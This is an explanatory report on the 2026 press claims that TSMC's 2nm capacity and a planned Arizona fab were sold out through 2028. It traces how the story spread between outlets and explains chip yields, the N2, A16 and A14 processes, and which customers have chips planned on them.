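# TSMC's 2nm capacity and its planned Arizona fab: the report that both were sold out

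## What was reported, and how contract chipmaking works

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is the world's largest contract chipmaker: other companies design chips, and TSMC makes them. Its newest manufacturing technology goes by the name 2-nanometer, or 2nm, and TSMC began volume production with it in the last quarter of 2025, as Williams reported in *2 nm Chip Ramp*. On March 30, 2026 the Korea Herald, an English-language newspaper in Seoul, reported that customers had already claimed nearly all the 2nm output TSMC could offer for years ahead. As relayed in Benzinga's *TSMC's Supply Squeeze Through 2028 Could Be This Chipmaker's Big Break*, the claim had three parts:

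- TSMC had "effectively booked out" its 2nm capacity through 2028.
- The orders came from Nvidia, Apple, AMD and Qualcomm.
- A planned factory in Arizona, due to start production around 2030, was "nearing full allocation" before construction had begun.

"Effectively" and "nearing" both allow for some remaining capacity, but other versions of the story left out at least "nearing". Two days earlier, Asia Business Daily's *Even Nvidia Can't Secure Supply* had described reservations for a fourth Arizona plant as "already fully booked". Chosun's *Samsung secures Tesla, NVIDIA orders as TSMC faces AI-driven demand surge* called the plant "fully reserved". Both articles drew on Taiwan's Economic Daily News. PC Gamer's *TSMC is reportedly sold out until 2028* relayed the Chosun story and described reservations as "already closed". The difference matters because a nearly full factory may still have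 room for a late customer.

The dates are also unclear. "Through 2028" includes 2028, while PC Gamer's "until 2028", taken literally, ends the shortage a year sooner. Farooqui (2026), writing on the same day as the Korea Herald, used both. Chosun's English text also says "until", but its opening line says capacity "for 2028" is effectively sold out, so the shortage probably includes 2028 and "until" is probably a translation error.

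### Designers, foundries and cloud companies

The four customers, Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and Apple, design their own processors and pay someone else to make them. A foundry manufactures chips to other companies' designs, in factories called fabs. TSMC is building several fabs at its Arizona site, one after another, which is why the reports mention a fourth.

Cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft buy AI processors in enormous numbers, install them in data centers, and either rent out the computing or use it themselves. They usually buy from Nvidia or AMD, which have the chips made by TSMC. But Google and Amazon now also design their own chips and need a foundry to make them. Google can therefore depend on TSMC both directly, for chips it designs, and indirectly, for chips it buys from Nvidia. TrendForce (2026), a market research firm in Taipei, relayed a Nikkei report that Google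 was considering Samsung, the second-largest foundry, for its next Axion processors, expected around 2028.

Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that customers were sharing multi-year roadmaps because they feared being "left behind" if they did not secure capacity, according to Culpium's *TSMC's N2 Node is Almost Booked Out for the Next Two Years*. Nvidia in turn has to secure supply for the chips in those roadmaps. A list of four TSMC customers therefore shows who places the orders, but gives little indication of who will run the chips.

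### One chip, from design to data center

TrendForce, citing Taiwan's Commercial Times, reported that Nvidia plans to launch its Feynman AI processor in 2028 on A16, which is closely related to TSMC's 2nm process.

Engineers describe in code what a chip should do, and software helps them turn that description into a layout of billions of transistors. The layout has to obey the rules of a particular process node, or generation of manufacturing technology. *Why TSMC's capacity crunch opens the door for Samsung's foundry* (Moon, 2026) explains that the nanometer figures in node names are labels for successive generations, not measurements. Samsung's "2nm" and TSMC's "2nm" processes follow different rules, and a layout for one can't be manufactured with the other without a good deal of redesign, so a designer has to choose a foundry early. In January 2026 TSMC told investors that it now engages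 with customers "at least two to three years in advance", according to the text of the earnings call on the industry site SemiWiki.

Nvidia sends the finished design to TSMC, a step called tape-out after the magnetic tapes that once carried the files. TSMC converts the design into masks, the plates that hold the pattern for each layer of the chip, and makes a small first batch. Nvidia tests the samples and often has to correct something, which can mean new masks and another wait. Volume production commonly starts about a year after the first tape-out.

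Foundries make chips on wafers, discs of silicon 300 mm across, each holding many copies of a chip. Machines lay down thin films, print patterns on them with light and etch away what is not needed, repeating this layer by layer. The whole process involves roughly a thousand steps or more and takes months. Foundries count capacity in wafers rather than chips because the machines take about as long to process a wafer whether it holds fifty large chips or several hundred small ones.

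Not every chip on the wafer works. The share that does is the yield, and it depends heavily on size. Some rough geometry shows how much. A 300 mm disc has an area of about 70,700 square millimeters. An AI processor of 800 square millimeters, close to the largest that today's lithography machines can print in one exposure, fits on it about 64 times, allowing for the incomplete chips around the rim. A phone processor of 100 square millimeters fits about 640 times. Now suppose flaws fall at random, with an average of D per square centimeter. In the simplest model a chip of area A escapes them all with probability e^(−AD). With D at 0.1, a round number for illustration and not TSMC's figure, about 45% of the large chips survive and about 90% of the small ones:

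| | Large AI processor | Phone processor |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 800 mm² | 100 mm² |
| Chips on a wafer | about 64 | about 640 |
| Yield at 0.1 flaws per cm² | about 45% | about 90% |
| Working chips from 10,000 wafers | about 290,000 | about 5.8 million |

Designers can rescue many of the flawed large chips by switching off the damaged part, so the real gap is narrower than twentyfold. It is still so wide that readers can infer almost nothing about the number of chips from "2nm capacity" unless they know which chips are being made.

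A working processor must still go through advanced packaging, in which TSMC or a specialist firm joins it to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. TSMC's main packaging method for AI chips is called CoWoS. The memory comes from other companies, chiefly SK hynix, Samsung and Micron. Server makers then mount the packaged units on boards, add networking, power supplies and cooling, and ship the racks to a data center, where the cloud company needs to have a building and electricity ready. A shortage at any of these stages holds up the rest.

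Given this sequence, if bookings cover the wafers TSMC starts through the end of 2028, the last of those chips will not reach data centers until well into 2029.

### TSMC's share of the market

TSMC took 72.5% of the world's foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). Its revenue was nearly $40.2 billion, about twelve times the $3.26 billion of Samsung's foundry business, which had a 5.9% share. China's SMIC had 5.4%. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) reports that TSMC's share was a record. Counterpoint Research's *Global Semiconductor Foundry Market Share* gives TSMC a similar share, 73% for two quarters in a row, of what it calls the pure-foundry market.

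Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, gave a much lower figure and expected TSMC's share to reach 44% in 2026. That is a share of a larger market, which IDC calls "Foundry 2.0" and which also includes companies that make non-memory chips of their own design. The narrower count is more useful to someone who wants to hire a manufacturer. However, it measures revenue rather than wafers and includes every kind of chip, even cheap parts made on decades-old processes, so it does not show any company's share of 2nm production.

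2nm was a very small business when customers were reported to have reserved years of its output. A new process goes through a ramp, the period between first volume production and planned output, when the foundry installs more machines and improves the yield. TrendForce recorded the first revenue from TSMC's 2nm process only in the second quarter of 2026, which began two days after the Korea Herald's report. By the third quarter, 2nm brought in 8% of TSMC's wafer revenue, against 33% for 3nm and 28% for 5nm, according to 郑 (2026) in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

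TrendForce found that demand for AI processors had also filled TSMC's older 5/4nm and 3nm lines in the second quarter. Tsai reported in *TSMC 3nm lead times surpass one year* (2026) that the wait for 3nm had passed a year by June. TSMC's leading-edge lines were generally full in 2026, so it would have been odd if 2nm had not been.

### Why capacity takes years

Even a customer with plenty of money cannot buy much extra leading-edge capacity for next year. According to The Information, TSMC told Nvidia and Broadcom, two of its most valuable customers, in January 2026 that it could not provide as much capacity as they wanted. *TSMC's capacity crunch leaves door ajar for Intel and Samsung* (van Gerven, 2026) discusses the report.

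The main obstacle to adding capacity is construction time. On an earnings call quoted by SemiWiki, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told analysts that a new fab takes two to three years to build, with "no shortcuts", and another one to two years to ramp up. A fab that TSMC decided on in March 2026, in response to the shortage reported that month, would reach full output between 2029 and 2031. On that timeline, 2nm output through 2028 has to come almost entirely from fabs that TSMC had already started or planned by the time of the report, plus any extra output it can get from existing lines.

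Some projects move faster. On its October 2026 earnings call, TSMC described an additional 3nm fab in Tainan, in southern Taiwan, with volume production planned for the first half of 2028, according to 张's *台积电法说会*, an account on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. That is quicker than two to three years, counting from the call, though work on a site can begin well before a company talks about it. Output would still have to ramp up after volume production starts.

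A foundry also doesn't keep spare fabs. Moon pointed out that depreciation, labor and maintenance cost much the same whether a production line is busy or idle, and Samsung's foundry business lost money for years partly because it had built advanced capacity without the orders to fill it. A foundry therefore wants to know who will use a fab before it pays to build one. Early reservations are partly how the industry plans, but the ones in the March report were surprising for how far ahead they ran and how much of the capacity they were said to fill.

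### What the claim leaves open

The claim does not specify which chips the four customers plan to make. The inclusion of Nvidia and AMD suggests AI processors, but according to TrendForce's summary of the Commercial Times report, the first 2nm customers were mainly Apple and Qualcomm, whose biggest products go into phones. AMD was due to follow from 2026 with CPUs, the general-purpose processors in computers and servers. Google and Amazon's cloud arm, which are not among the four, were aiming for the third and fourth quarters of 2027. Nvidia's Feynman would not arrive until 2028 and would use A16, so Nvidia's place on the list may depend on whether A16 counts as 2nm.

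The claim also came without a wafer count. "Sold out" means that orders fill capacity, and capacity keeps growing during a production ramp, so a sold-out 2028 could mean a modest number of wafers or a very large one.

The reports use "booked", "reserved" and "allocated" interchangeably, but a customer's claim on future capacity can be anything from a forecast it is free to revise to a contract it has paid for in advance. If AI spending slowed, the amount of 2028 output that might become available again would depend on which of these the four companies had given TSMC.

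It is unclear which Arizona factory the reports mean. Benzinga mentions only a planned facility. Chosun and PC Gamer specify the fourth fab, but Chosun expected it to specialize in processes beyond 2nm, while PC Gamer expected it to make 2nm chips. Culpium describes a third Arizona phase, for 2nm and A16, that should reach volume production at the end of the decade, so a date of "around 2030" fits more than one building.

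## Where the claim came from and how well it is sourced

The Korea Herald's claim combined two originally separate stories. One, about customers reserving factories in Arizona, dates back to early 2025. The other, about a general shortage of 2nm capacity, did not include the date 2028 until March 2026. Both seem to have reached the Korean press mainly through one Taiwanese business newspaper, the Economic Daily News. Other reporting supports the 2nm story much better than it supports the Arizona story.

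### Arizona reservations since 2025

In March 2025 C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, said at a press conference at Taiwan's presidential office in Taipei that the company's American output was booked through late 2027. APH Networks' *TSMC's Arizona chip fab production is sold out through late 2027* excerpts a Tom's Hardware article on the event. Wei said Apple, AMD, Broadcom, Nvidia and Qualcomm had asked for more American capacity even though TSMC quoted 25–30% more for chips made there. He had a reason to stress customer demand, because he was assuring people that expansion abroad would not come at Taiwan's expense. His public statement about TSMC's own orders is still the best evidence in this history.

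But Wei's remark covered very little of what the 2026 reports claimed. The output he described included no 2nm chips, because Arizona's first fab makes 4nm chips and the second should start making 3nm chips in the second half of 2027 at the earliest.

An Economic Daily News column dated May 19, 2025 went much further. A Korean partner, Asia Business Daily, published it in English as *TSMC's New U.S. Plants Already Fully Booked*. Citing an unnamed industry insider and someone in Taiwan's securities industry, the column said customers had secured volumes at Arizona's third plant and at three more planned after it. It also named Mark Liu as TSMC's chairman when Wei held the post, which casts doubt on its accuracy. The fourth fab is one of the three later plants, so the most striking part of the March 2026 claim, that customers were reserving a factory before construction, was already ten months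 old.

The Economic Daily News returned to the subject in March 2026, and TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Eyes 2H27 3nm Mass Production at Arizona Fab 2* (2026) summarized its article on March 24. According to the summary, customers had gradually reserved the three upcoming fabs, and the reservations had spread to "angstrom-class" processes such as A16, which are named in tenths of a nanometer. TrendForce described this as "suggesting" that customers had also booked a fourth fab. Several details match the 2025 column: a forecast that 20% of TSMC's capacity would be overseas by 2028, a 70/30 split between Taiwan and the United States for the most advanced processes by 2030, and most of the same customers. The article may contain some new reporting, but much of it looks like an update of the old column.

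The inference about the fourth fab is weak. Customers can reserve some angstrom-class capacity without filling a factory. The third Arizona fab is also due to make A16 wafers, according to Culpium, so the reservations may be for that fab rather than the fourth.

The headlines left this out. TrendForce's headline described four American fabs as "Said to Be Fully Booked", and Zuhair, in *TSMC's Arizona Fabs Are So Overbooked That Customers Are Already Reserving Capacity*, described the fourth as "entirely booked". Zuhair also translated a passage in which unnamed industry observers said that Apple, Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm wanted backup production outside Taiwan for geopolitical reasons. That explains why they might reserve capacity in Arizona, but doesn't indicate how much they reserved.

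### How 2028 entered the story

By early February 2026, the Economic Daily News was reporting that orders had filled TSMC's 2nm capacity. TrendForce's *TSMC 2nm Reportedly Tight Amid Mobile, HPC Demand* repeated the report without giving an end date for the bookings.

Around the end of that month, Culpium, a newsletter written in Taipei, published a more detailed account from its own sources. It said TSMC was urging customers to apply for 2nm capacity as far ahead as the second quarter of 2027. Large amounts were "close to sold out" for the next two years, but "bookings are still available". That two-year period would end in early 2028, most of a year short of the later claim. Culpium also said larger customers were booking two to three years ahead, which would take the longest bookings into 2029.

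The same week, Nvidia's finance chief told investors that it had inventory and supply commitments for shipments "extending into calendar 2027". She said the company did not use the term "sold out" for 2027 "yet". She was talking about Nvidia's products rather than TSMC's wafers, but Nvidia is a TSMC customer, and she spoke on the record and much more cautiously than the press did a month later.

The date 2028 then appeared in a March 22 story by the Taiwanese business site cnYES, which reported that Nvidia could not secure all the A16 capacity it wanted for Feynman, its 2028 AI processor. Nvidia would therefore make only the most critical parts on A16 and move the others to a 3nm process. *Nvidia Hits A Snag?* (Malik, 2026) noted that cnYES had cited "industry reports".

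The Economic Daily News published its own version on March 23. According to Investing.com's account, republished by TradingPedia (2026), demand from AI companies such as Nvidia and Meta had filled TSMC's 2nm capacity through 2028 "and possibly beyond". A news flash the same day, GMT8 Press' *TSMC's 2-nanometer process capacity is in serious shortage* (2026), reported a queue lasting until "after 2028" and counted A16 as part of 2nm.

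Neither account of March 23 mentions Apple, AMD or Qualcomm. The Korea Herald names the same four customers as the Economic Daily News article about Arizona, which describes them as American companies that welcomed TSMC's expansion abroad. Somebody may have copied the list from one story to the other, and Meta was dropped. The list could still be right, since all four are large TSMC customers with reasons to want 2nm chips, but it is weak evidence of who had reserved capacity in 2028.

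### How the two stories merged

Asia Business Daily had combined the two stories by March 28, crediting industry sources and Taiwanese media. It quoted the Economic Daily News as saying even Nvidia might not receive enough 2nm capacity. The Korea Herald's article followed on March 30, and Benzinga traced its 2nm claim to "industry reports". English-language technology sites then repeated the Korean articles. In Dataconomy's version, *TSMC's advanced chip capacity is booked out through 2028*, Çıtak (2026) removed the word "reportedly".

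| Date (2026) | Account | 2nm capacity | Arizona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late February | Culpium | "close to sold out" for two years | no claim about bookings |
| March 23 | Economic Daily News, via TradingPedia | full "through 2028 and possibly beyond" | not mentioned |
| March 24 | Economic Daily News, via TrendForce | no claim about bookings | reservations "suggesting" a booked fourth fab |
| March 28 | Asia Business Daily | TSMC "fully booked with orders until 2028" | fourth fab "already fully booked" |
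| March 30 | Korea Herald, via Benzinga | "effectively booked out" through 2028 | planned fab "nearing full allocation" |
| By March 31 | Chosun | "fully booked until 2028" | fourth fab "fully reserved" |
| March 31 | PC Gamer | all of TSMC "reportedly sold out until 2028" | fourth fab "already closed" |
| March 31 | Çıtak | four customers reserved "all slots" through 2028 | not mentioned |

Asia Business Daily published its stronger version before the Herald published its more careful "nearing". The dates therefore don't support the idea that other outlets changed "nearing" to "closed" as they copied the Herald. The Herald either toned the claim down or had information of its own. Later reports did drop the earlier hedge "suggesting". PC Gamer was quoting Chosun, so "closed" and "fully reserved" are probably different translations of the same Korean wording.

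TradingPedia used both "until" and "through" for the Economic Daily News report of March 23, so the confusion between them is as old as the claim. The phrase "possibly beyond" supports "through," because it makes much more sense if the bookings already covered 2028. Later versions dropped that phrase, so in this respect they claimed less than the original.

In May, the Korean business outlet Edaily reported that a "significant volume" of TSMC's most advanced capacity was booked "until after 2028". That is a longer period than most of the March articles gave, but a smaller share of the capacity. Nenni reposted the Edaily article as *AI Bottleneck Shifts to CPU… AMD Entrusts 2nm to Samsung*.

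Chosun also gives a puzzling date for the claim, attributing it to reports "on the 20th", three days before the Economic Daily News story that seems to have introduced the 2028 date. PC Gamer cited Chosun on March 31, so the Chosun article probably appeared in the last days of March, and "20th" is probably a mistake in writing or translation. If read literally, it would make Chosun's source look like an earlier, separate report.

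### What other reporting supports

The number of articles makes the evidence look stronger than it is. TrendForce's news pages summarize other outlets' reporting, and its news editors work separately from its research team. The Korean articles were mainly about Samsung's chance to win customers and mentioned TSMC's order book as background.

The Herald did speak to people in the industry. OnMSFT quotes one of the Herald's unnamed officials saying that foundry bottlenecks "have become severe", though the officials' other comments were about Samsung. The Indian news agency ANI also summarized the Herald's reporting, in Lokmat Times' *AI boom strains Taiwan's SMC capacity, opens door for Samsung* (2026). That summary says executives and analysts expected tight supply "through 2026", and does not mention 2028 or Arizona. A shortage through at least 2026 is compatible with bookings through 2028,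 but it is a far weaker claim.

TSMC did not immediately respond to Benzinga's questions, but that reveals little about whether the claim is true. 董's *AI需求催化台积电加速扩产，2纳米月产能年底冲刺12万片* relayed from the Economic Daily News in September 2026 that the company makes a practice of not commenting on customers or market rumors. Wei's 2025 remark about Arizona shows that TSMC sometimes reveals how full a site is without saying which customer has reserved what. None of the March articles cites a comparable statement from TSMC about 2nm capacity in 2028.

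The best later corroboration came from Nikkei Asia, which drew on its own sources in June 2026. PR Times' *TSMC's Advanced Chip Capacity Tightens, Samsung Foundry Sees Surge in Inquiries* (2026) carries a full summary of Nikkei's report by Taiwan's Central News Agency. Six industry insiders told Nikkei that Samsung was receiving many more inquiries about advanced chipmaking. One senior source described TSMC's advanced capacity as "extremely tight" and said smaller Chinese customers were struggling to place new orders.

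This is independent evidence of a shortage, but the six insiders were describing interest in Samsung, and the summary doesn't mention Arizona or TSMC's bookings for 2028. Nikkei reported that AMD, like Google, was talking to Samsung about chips for 2028. One would expect such talks if TSMC had little capacity left that year, though another executive told Nikkei that geopolitics was also pushing American customers to use more than one foundry.

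Nikkei's findings then went through the same process as the March claim. Semafor's *Challengers gain ground as chip market heats up* (2026) described TSMC as "at production capacity", which refers to how busy its factories are now. TweakTown's *AMD, Google, Tesla, and Groq turn to Samsung Foundry* said TSMC's capacity was "fully booked". A reader who had already seen the Korean articles could easily have taken this as confirmation of the claim about 2028.

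Other evidence also points to a real shortage. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight as AWS, MediaTek, TPU shift* (Chen, 2026) reported in September that 2nm and 3nm were still in short supply. Chen's supply-chain sources said that Nvidia and Apple dominated TSMC's advanced capacity, and that Amazon's chip design unit had recently obtained more 3nm capacity as TSMC adjusted its allocations. So a customer could still get more capacity on a process that was supposedly full.

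Something similar seems to have happened with 2nm. 董 relayed an Economic Daily News report that Apple, Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and MediaTek had recently raised their 2nm reservations by another 10–20%, while TSMC expanded faster than the market had expected. If that is right, the March bookings covered the capacity TSMC was planning at the time, and customers could order more once TSMC planned to add more. MediaTek's reservation is also evidence against the claim that four companies held "all slots", though MediaTek may have booked after March.

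It is well established that 2nm capacity was very tight in 2026 and that large customers were reserving it years ahead. Culpium's reporting makes "nearly full into early 2028" credible. The claim that capacity was full until the end of 2028 rests mostly on the Economic Daily News and its unnamed sources. It is plausible, since Culpium reported that larger customers were booking up to three years ahead, but nobody has confirmed it on the record.

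The Arizona claim is much less well sourced. Neither Nikkei's reporting, as summarized, nor Chen's sources support it, and every specific account of a booked fourth fab appears to trace back to the Economic Daily News. That newspaper's column first reported in May 2025 that customers were securing volumes there. TSMC announced that it was applying for permits to build the fab only eight months later, as AZ Central's *Is TSMC poised for more expansion in Phoenix amid AI boom?* (2026) reported in January 2026. Customers may well have told TSMC that they wanted capacity in the fourth fab, but the published evidence does not show that they had booked all or nearly all of it.

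## What "2nm" covers: the N2 process, its variants and the chips made on it

TSMC uses "2nm" for its N2 process and for a family of closely related processes, so Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Nvidia may not all be waiting for the same one. Nvidia reportedly plans to use a related process, A16, for Feynman. A16 supplies power to the chip differently than N2 does.

### A gate on every side

A transistor is a switch. Current flows through a sliver of silicon called the channel, and a voltage on a nearby electrode, called the gate, turns the flow on or off. As engineers made channels shorter, gates became worse at shutting them off, so some current now leaks through transistors that are supposed to be off. Each leak is tiny, but a large chip has tens of billions of transistors, so together the leaks waste power and produce heat.

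TSMC's 3nm chips use FinFETs, transistors whose channel stands up from the surface like a fin. The gate covers the fin's top and two sides, and has the least control at the base, where the fin joins the silicon underneath. N2 is TSMC's first process with nanosheet transistors, in which the channel is a stack of thin horizontal sheets and the gate surrounds each one. As TechSpot explains, this gives the gate tighter control and reduces leakage, so the transistors can be smaller without becoming slower.

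Tighter control also lets the transistor work at a lower voltage, which saves power. The power a chip uses for switching is roughly proportional to CV²f, where C is the capacitance of the circuits, V the voltage and f the switching rate. Because the voltage is squared, lowering it by 10% cuts switching power by 19%.

Nanosheets also give designers more choice, because they can use wider or narrower sheets, whereas they can strengthen a FinFET only by adding whole fins. According to TSMC's annual report for 2025, the 2nm family has new capacitors too, which hold charge near the transistors, and a wiring layer with lower resistance. So nanosheets probably don't account for all of N2's improvement over 3nm.

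### What the improvement is worth

TSMC compares N2 with N3E, an enhanced version of its 3nm process. According to company figures reported by Tom's Hardware, N2 is 10–15% faster at the same power, or uses 25–30% less power at the same speed. Designers can choose either gain or some of each, but not both in full. N2 also fits about 15% more transistors into a given area on a chip that mixes logic, memory and analog circuits, as almost all processors do. For logic alone, the gain is up to 20%.

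The power saving is probably the most valuable of these, though a phone or a data center gets only part of it. If the main processor accounts for 30% of a phone's battery drain, cutting its power by 30% reduces the total by 9%, and the battery lasts about 10% longer. If the logic in AI processors uses half of a data center's electricity, and memory, networking and cooling use the rest, the same cut saves 15% of the total, and the operator can run about 18% more processors on the same supply. These shares are illustrative, but they show why the saving is worth more to a cloud company than to a phone owner, who gets a couple of extra hours of battery life. The cloud company can sell more computing even when it can't get a bigger grid connection.

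Extra speed is harder to use. A phone has no fan, so it can't run at top speed for long before it gets hot. AI processors often spend time waiting for data from memory, and faster transistors don't shorten that wait.

Higher density could shrink a 100-square-millimeter phone chip to about 87 square millimeters, which gives roughly 15% more chips per wafer. Designers of large AI processors, which are already near the maximum size, tend to keep the area and add circuits instead. Neither kind of chip necessarily gets cheaper. In TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), finance chief Wendell Huang warned that equipping a fab for N2 costs "substantially" more than equipping it for the same number of N3 wafers.

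### N2P, A16 and A14

N2P is a refinement of N2. TSMC says on its technology page that N2P is 5% faster, keeps the same design rules and could account for most N2 adoptions. Customers can therefore move an N2 design to N2P with relatively little work, and many chips that the press calls "2nm" may be made on N2P. N2X, a version for chips that need the highest speeds, was expected in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 2nm N2 process node enters production this year*. Design & Reuse's *TSMC Highlights 2nm and Advanced Packaging Progress* (2026) reports that TSMC introduced another variant, N2U, in July 2026.

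A16 is a bigger change because it puts the lines that carry power on the back of the wafer, underneath the transistors, an arrangement TSMC calls Super Power Rail. On an ordinary chip, all the wiring sits above the transistors. Power lines there take up space that signal lines could use, and the power loses some voltage as it travels down through many layers of thin wire. Moving the power lines to the back frees the front for signals and shortens the path for power.

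The benefit is greatest in chips that draw a lot of power and have very crowded wiring, such as AI processors. TSMC recommends A16 for high-performance computing (HPC), its category for AI, server and PC chips. A phone chip draws far less power, so its designer has less reason to pay for the extra manufacturing steps.

A14 is the next full generation and uses a second version of the nanosheet transistor. TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) gives A14's expected gains over N2 and puts risk production, meaning early manufacture before the process is fully proven, in 2027 and volume production in 2028. Two further versions, A13 and A12, should follow in 2029. A13 shrinks A14 layouts slightly, and A12 adds power lines on the back of the chip, much as A16 does for N2.

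| Process | Main change | Speed gain, or power saving | Compared with | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | nanosheet transistors | 10–15%, or 25–30% | N3E | began in late 2025 |
| N2P | refined N2 | 18%, or 36% | N3E | planned for second half of 2026 |
| A16 | power lines on the back | 8–10%, or 15–20% | N2P | planned for second half of 2026 |
| A14 | second-generation nanosheets | 10–15%, or 25–30% | N2 | planned for 2028 |

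The baselines in the table differ, so A16 looks weaker than it is. If the gains for N2P and A16 multiply, an A16 chip would use 46–49% less power than an N3E chip at the same speed. Real products seldom reach such combined targets in full, but even part of that saving would be attractive to a company moving from 3nm straight to A16.

It isn't clear whether A16 production began on time. A headline on the industry site Design & Reuse, *TSMC Completes Development of 1.6nm A16 Process; Mass Production Set for Q4*, suggests it was due in the last quarter of 2026. In October, TSMC's executives gave prepared updates on N3, N2 and A14 but didn't mention A16, according to the transcript published with 张's article.

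### Whether a 2nm booking includes A16

TSMC counts A16 as part of its 2nm family, although the name, meaning 1.6 nanometers, suggests the generation after 2nm. Wei told investors in January that "N2, N2P, A16 and its derivatives" made up the N2 family, and TSMC had already used the phrase "our 2nm family" for the same group in 2025. TrendForce's *TSMC N3 Tightens on AI Demand* (2026) shows that Wei grouped them this way again in April, less than three weeks after the Korea Herald's report. At its 2026 technology symposium, TSMC also gave a single forecast for the growth of N2 and A16 capacity, according to Borecraft's blog post *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one*.

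Counting them together makes good technical sense because, according to TSMC's annual report, A16 uses the 2nm process and its design rules, with the new power delivery added. Much of the equipment that makes N2 wafers should therefore be able to make A16 wafers too, and an order for A16 would take up capacity that N2 customers could have used. A14 has new dimensions and belongs to a separate family.

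The press has been less consistent about what counts as 2nm. One March 23 account included A16, while Chosun described the fourth Arizona fab as a site for processes beyond 2nm, which could mean A16, A14 or both. But a supply-chain source who says "2nm is full" is quite likely using TSMC's own grouping, and under that grouping Nvidia's presence on the list is easy to explain.

Although A16 counts as 2nm, it could run short while some N2 capacity remains if TSMC has too little of the extra equipment needed to build power lines on the back of a wafer. This may be what happened in the cnYES story from March, in which Nvidia couldn't get all the A16 wafers it wanted. A phone company ordering N2 wafers might not have had the same trouble.

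### Which chips use it

Apple was the first N2 customer and started with chips for a forthcoming MacBook, according to Culpium's sources. The Chinese electronics site EETOP, in *流片数量高出3倍！2nm 比 3nm 更卷* (2026), expected Apple's A20 Pro, a 2nm chip for the iPhone 18 Pro models, in September 2026. TrendForce's *TSMC 2nm Gains Steam* (2025) lists three Apple chips, the A20, M6 and R2. Apple uses M-series chips in its Macs, so the M6 could be the MacBook chip Culpium's sources meant.

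AMD has at least two 2nm products on the way. In April 2025, Tom's Hardware identified AMD's next server processor, code-named Venice, as an N2 chip. EETOP also lists the MI455X, an AI processor that will compete with Nvidia's. EETOP expects Qualcomm's 2nm chip to go into top-end Android phones in 2027.

The only Nvidia chip named in the reports is Feynman, on A16. EETOP cites an unnamed report that Nvidia is among the customers pushing TSMC to add 2nm capacity, but it doesn't connect this to a particular chip. Nvidia could have another product planned for N2 or N2P, but on the published evidence it counts as a 2nm customer only because of A16. Perhaps only part of Feynman will use that process, since cnYES reported that Nvidia would move the less critical pieces to 3nm.

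| Company | Product | Process | Expected | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | MacBook chip; A20 Pro for phones | N2; "2nm" | 2026 | Culpium's sources; EETOP |
| AMD | Venice server processor | N2 | 2026 | Tom's Hardware |
| AMD | MI455X AI processor | "2nm" | no date given | EETOP |
| Qualcomm | top-end phone chip | "2nm" | phones in 2027 | EETOP |
| Nvidia | Feynman AI processor | A16 | 2028 | Commercial Times; cnYES |
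| MediaTek | top-end phone chip | "2nm" | production in late 2026 | company announcement |
| Google, Amazon | their own chips | "2nm" | second half of 2027 | Commercial Times |

The March reports left out Taiwan's MediaTek, although its 2nm phone chip is one of the best-documented products in the table. MediaTek announced in September 2025 that it had taped out the chip, its first on 2nm, and would start mass production in late 2026. With production that close, it had almost certainly arranged for wafers before March 2026. It therefore probably held some of the capacity that supposedly belonged to four American companies, and not only capacity that TSMC added later.

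It is less clear whether Broadcom is a 2nm customer. EETOP, citing the Economic Daily News, names it among the customers driving TSMC's 3nm expansion but doesn't mention it for 2nm. Broadcom helps other companies design their own AI chips, and Google is one of its largest partners, so one report may list Broadcom and another Google for the same wafers. A list of chip companies can also leave out the cloud company that will use the chips. The number of customers listed is therefore a poor guide to the number of separate claims on TSMC's capacity.

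EETOP relays a rumor that Apple will stay on 2nm for no more than two generations and then move to A14, TSMC's 1.4nm process, to escape the shortage. If the first generation arrives in 2026, the third would come in 2028, the year TSMC plans to start A14 production. Apple would still want N2 wafers that year for Macs and older iPhones, but its newest phone chip might no longer need them. If the rumor is true, a large Apple booking for 2028 would be less certain than one for 2027, though any delay to A14 would keep Apple on N2 for longer.

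### Four times as many tape-outs

The number of finished designs also suggests that interest goes well beyond four companies. Wang (2026) reported on July 16, 2026, that, according to TSMC, customers had handed over four times as many designs for N2 as they had for 3nm at the same stage. The figure isn't in the transcript of TSMC's earnings call that day, so the company must have given it elsewhere.

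EETOP repeated the number in August but left out the words "at the same stage", which turned it into the much bigger claim that N2 already had four times as many tape-outs as 3nm had gathered over several years of production. Sohail's earlier article, *TSMC's 2nm Process is Reportedly Recording 1.5 Times More Tape-Outs*, put the multiple at 1.5 and seems to date from the first half of 2026. The ratio may have risen since then, but a jump from 1.5 to four in a few months would be very fast, so the two figures probably count different things.

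The comparison also makes N2 look somewhat better than it should. The first version of 3nm had few customers besides Apple, because most other designers waited for N3E. Four times the 3nm figure may therefore still be fairly small, and Wang's report gives no total.

A tape-out is nevertheless a much stronger sign of interest than a press report about bookings. By that point the customer has usually spent years on a design it can't easily move to another foundry, and masks for a leading-edge chip cost millions of dollars. By one estimate, in a SemiWiki forum post, TSMC's N2 had received more than 90% of tape-outs for all 2nm-class processes, including those of Intel and Samsung.

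A tape-out doesn't show how many wafers the customer will buy. At the rough yields given in the first section, 100 million phone chips would need about 170,000 wafers, while 100,000 specialized AI processors would need about 3,400. Each design counts as one tape-out, although the first needs fifty times as many wafers. Some designs never reach volume production, and a product assembled from several different chips can require several tape-outs.

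Tape-outs also take a year or more to turn into sales. In the second quarter of 2026, 2nm brought in only 3% of TSMC's wafer revenue, despite the designs customers had already submitted. Most designs taped out around the middle of 2026 would reach volume production in 2027 or later and could stay in production through 2028. This timing is consistent with a shortage in those years, but a customer whose product sells badly can still order fewer wafers than it planned.

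## What capacity is and how fast TSMC is adding it

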